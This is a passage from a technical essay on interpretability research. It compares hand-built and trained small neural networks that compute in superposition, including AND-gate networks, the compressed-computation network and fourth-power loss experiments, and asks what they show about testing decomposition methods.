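The codes were clear enough for Adler and colleagues to read the formula from them. They took the absolute values of the first-layer weights and matched each feature to the one with the most similar column. This almost always recovered every pair if the network had seen enough data to learn the formula well.

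The two results may differ because each feature enters 99 gates in the universal AND task but only one in the eight-gate task. This matches Adler and Shavit's rule of using output codes only for features with few gates, although the weights learned for all pairs are far denser than the hand-built ones. The experiments also differ in their losses, outputs and numbers of features, so the number of gates per feature is only a plausible explanation.

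### What the hand-built codes leave out

The eight-gate network also contained neurons that the construction lacks. These neurons have negative output weights, so their activity counts as evidence that no gate is true. The two inputs of a gate usually have opposite signs in such a neuron and cancel when both are present. When features from two different gates are present, their codes may overlap and produce a false signal, which these neurons offset.

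In some networks these neurons are essential. Adler and colleagues followed the training of a 32-neuron network on an OR of four ANDs, each with four inputs. The output codes had formed by the second pass through the data, when the error was still about 55%. The error disappeared only after the negative neurons settled into a different pattern of weights. On another task, detecting four 1s in a row, a decoder using only the output codes was wrong on about 7% of inputs, compared with about 1% for the whole network.

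A trained network may use a different formula from the one that generated its data. Adler and colleagues trained a network on an AND of eight ORs, each taking two features. Its first layer detected pairs in which both features were absent, rather than computing the ORs as they had expected, and the network output true if there were no such pairs. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, but a scorer who listed the eight ORs as the true mechanisms would mark a correct decomposition wrong.

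These networks also provide little evidence about superposition. With four-input gates and 16, 32 or 64 neurons, training errors began when the number of gates reached roughly the number of neurons. Adler and colleagues therefore say that they do not really achieve superposition here, though they add that networks with two-input gates can handle many more gates. By comparison, the hand-built example with 4,000 neurons computes 10,000 gates.

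### The compressed-computation network

Trained networks have the opposite weakness as test cases, since researchers can be wrong about how they work. The clearest example is the network that Braun and colleagues trained to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse inputs. A connection around the neurons copied x to the output, leaving the 50 neurons to compute 100 ReLU functions.

A network without superposition could compute 50 of the functions exactly and ignore the rest. Inputs range from −1 to 1, so ignoring a function gives an average squared error of 1/6 when its input is present. Averaged over all 100 functions, the loss of this naive solution is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower loss, which looked like computation in superposition. Researchers later used the network to test decomposition methods.

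*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* traced the advantage to an accident of the design. The network stored the inputs along 100 random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions, and read its outputs along the same directions. Two such directions typically overlap by about 0.03, so the copied signal added a little of every input to every output. If W_E is the matrix of directions, the neurons' real target was

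ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_EᵀW_E.

The term Mx, which mixes the inputs, was an unintended part of the task. When the experimenters set M to zero, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixing term returned to the naive loss as soon as they fine-tuned it without the term. When they replaced M with random matrices, the loss fell as the typical size of the entries increased, up to about 0.03.

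A short calculation shows why the mixing term matters. Suppose only input j is present and it is positive. The network has no biases, so the output of its neurons is x_j times column j of the matrix

A = W_out·ReLU(W_in),

whose rank is at most 50. Without the mixing term, A should equal the 100 × 100 identity matrix. Any matrix of rank 50 misses the identity by a total squared error of at least 50, which is what the naive solution achieves. On these inputs, then, no way of sharing the neurons can beat the naive loss.

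With the mixing term, the target becomes I + M. This matrix is larger in some directions than in others, so the best 50 directions capture more than half of it. The trained neurons concentrated on roughly these 50. If M is random and symmetric, and the network fits I + M as well as its rank allows when the input is positive and outputs zero when the input is negative, the loss is lowest when the entries of M have a typical size of 0.028. This is close to the value in the experiment.

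Decomposition methods had found about one component per function in this network. They may have described its weights accurately, but this result is not evidence that they can separate functions computed in superposition. The network still has no complete explanation. A hand-written solution derived only from M beats the naive loss but does not match the trained network.

### Training with a fourth-power loss

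*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, from July 2026, removes the copying connection, which also removes the mixing term. The network has 50 neurons and must compute the ReLU of 100 inputs, each present 2% of the time. A network trained on squared error still learns only half of the functions. A network trained on the fourth power of the error learns all 100 about equally well, and its loss is about 28 times lower than that of the naive solution.

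An example with one neuron and two features that are never present together shows the effect of the fourth power. The neuron can produce the correct output for one feature and always give 0 for the other, which causes a single error of 1, or it can produce 1/2 at both outputs whenever either feature is present, which causes four errors of 1/2. The squared errors add up to 1 in both cases, but the fourth powers add up to 1 in the first case and 1/4 in the second.

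This example also shows that evenly spread errors are weak evidence for computation in superposition, because a neuron that gives the same output for both features does not distinguish them. In the trained network, most input weights are close to 0.34 or −0.02, and the large ones give each feature a code of five to seven neurons. Each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codes. The network passed a stricter test, in which the experimenters moved one feature's activations onto the neurons of a second feature's code. The largest output was always the second feature's.

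A description with three numbers reproduces most of the network's performance, with a loss 1.13 times the original. One number replaces all the weights inside the codes, another replaces all the weights outside them, and the third scales a readout calculated from the input weights. The codes come from the trained network. The experimenters also tried codes of their own, with five neurons per feature.

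| Codes in the three-number network | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| the trained network's own | 1.13 |
| every neuron in equally many codes, overlaps reduced | 1.12 |
| random, overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| every neuron in equally many codes, overlaps left as drawn | 1.67 |
| random, overlaps left as drawn | 1.90 |

The remaining 13% comes from the exact input weights and from details of the readout, neither of which is fully explained. Some of the variation in the weights compensates for crowding, since neurons in more codes have smaller weights. These details may not matter much for scoring, because a typical column of trained weights has a cosine of about 0.97 with its 0/1 code, based on the published averages, well above a matching threshold of 0.9.

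*Neural networks learn Bloom filters* (Gibson, 2026) reports similar codes on another task. The network receives a few tokens from a large vocabulary and must assign equal probability to each of them and zero to all others. It learned a sparse code for each token, and its mistakes resemble those of a hand-written design. An absent token receives probability when the codes of the present tokens together cover its whole code. The explanation of this network is also incomplete, and Gibson notes that there is no evidence that language models use the mechanism.

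These two networks are the best evidence that training can produce codes like the hand-built ones. But both compute a function of each feature separately, whereas an AND combines two features. The trained AND layers have either dense weights or about as many neurons as gates.

### How far planted networks resemble trained ones

Most of the constructions use random codes, but training seems to produce different ones. In the table above, the plain random code has 1.7 times the loss of the trained network's own code. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* found a similar gap in networks with 200 neurons and 400 features. After training with a fourth-power loss, a linear readout with a cutoff could detect every feature when up to about eight were present. The limit was about six for a random code and one after training with squared error.

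The same paper found the opposite in language models. It examined 40 published matrices, 24 of them sparse-autoencoder dictionaries and 16 from the layers of one model. Even with the best linear readout, all 40 had more interference than random codes of the same shape. In each, some feature was also certain to become unreadable with 4 to 40 fewer features present than in the random codes. Autoencoders trained on a randomly initialised model came much closer to the random codes, so the extra interference reflects what the trained model had learned. A dictionary is only an estimate of a model's features, but these results suggest that random codes may be too easy a test.

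Trained networks also compute with less exact values than planted ones. In the networks Adler and colleagues trained on ANDs, neurons supporting a true output had an average bias of −0.61 instead of −1. The network with the fourth-power loss outputs only about 81% of the correct value for a present feature, because smaller outputs leak less into the others. If a decomposition of that network also outputs 0.81, the shortfall comes from the network, not the decomposition method.

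The mechanism a network learns also depends on its inputs. In the compressed-computation network, training with common instead of rare features resulted in half of the functions having one neuron each. In the networks of Adler and colleagues, about half the neurons were negative when half the training examples were true, and very few were negative when 90% of the examples were true. All these experiments used simple artificial inputs, without the many correlations between features in real text.

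The networks are also small and mostly have a single hidden layer. In a version of the fourth-power experiment with 1,000 functions and 500 neurons, the network spread its errors evenly, but the experimenters did not check it for codes. They also leave open whether deeper trained networks develop anything like the correction layers of Hänni and colleagues.

The tasks given to hand-built networks may be more realistic than their weights. To recall a fact about Michael Jordan, a language model has to respond to the combination of "Michael" and "Jordan", since many other people share each name. A model that stores more such facts than it has neurons needs something like an AND layer in superposition.

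### When a failure counts

Failure on a planted network might count against a method even if success doesn't carry over to trained networks. A method meant to find the mechanisms of neural networks in general should work on a small network with clean, known mechanisms. If it doesn't, there is little reason to trust it on a language model, where nobody can check the answer.

This reply is sound only if the planted list is the only correct answer, and often it isn't. The athlete network, for example, has two exact lists, and a method that returns either one has not failed. A method may also return a third list that nobody had considered. If that list adds up to the weights, needs as few pieces on each input and has pieces of equally low rank, the method has met its objective. The result is then evidence against the claim that these requirements uniquely identify the true mechanisms, not against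 the training procedure.

A failure can also come from something specific to hand-built networks. For example, exactly thresholded gates have zero gradients, and random signs make even the true list fail adversarial removals. Trained networks have softer gates, so zero gradients may not be a problem there.

A planted network with heavily overlapping codes may also be harder to decompose than the trained networks a method is meant for. Building a series of networks with increasing overlap and reporting where the method starts to fail is more informative than testing one such network. A failure is serious if it happens even when the codes barely overlap and the true list scores better on the method's own objective.

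Success is weaker evidence, because a method can rely on regularities that only planted networks have. When each feature enters one gate, a program that looked for identical columns in C₀ would find every gate. It would find nothing in a trained network, where the matching columns are only similar. Adding small random changes to the planted weights would show whether a method relies on exact matches.

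The fourth-power network allows a more direct check because its three-number copy has the same codes and cleaner weights. A researcher could run a decomposition method on both networks. If the method found the codes only in the copy, its success would depend on the clean weights. Similar scores on both would be some evidence that results on planted networks also apply to trained networks, at least those of this kind.

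Li and colleagues propose a way to measure how closely a trained AND layer follows their own construction, in which the readout for a pair is a sum of one readout per feature. The researcher fits such sums to the trained readouts and measures what is left over. The researcher can also use the fitted part to predict which inputs the layer should fail on, and compare them with the actual failures.

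The dense layer in *Compressed Computation* should do badly on this test. Its readout for a pair depends on whether a neuron's two weights have the same sign, and no sum of one readout per feature closely approximates that pattern. A method's score on a network built to Li and colleagues' design would therefore be weak evidence of how well the method handles this trained layer, although the network and the layer both compute the AND of every pair.
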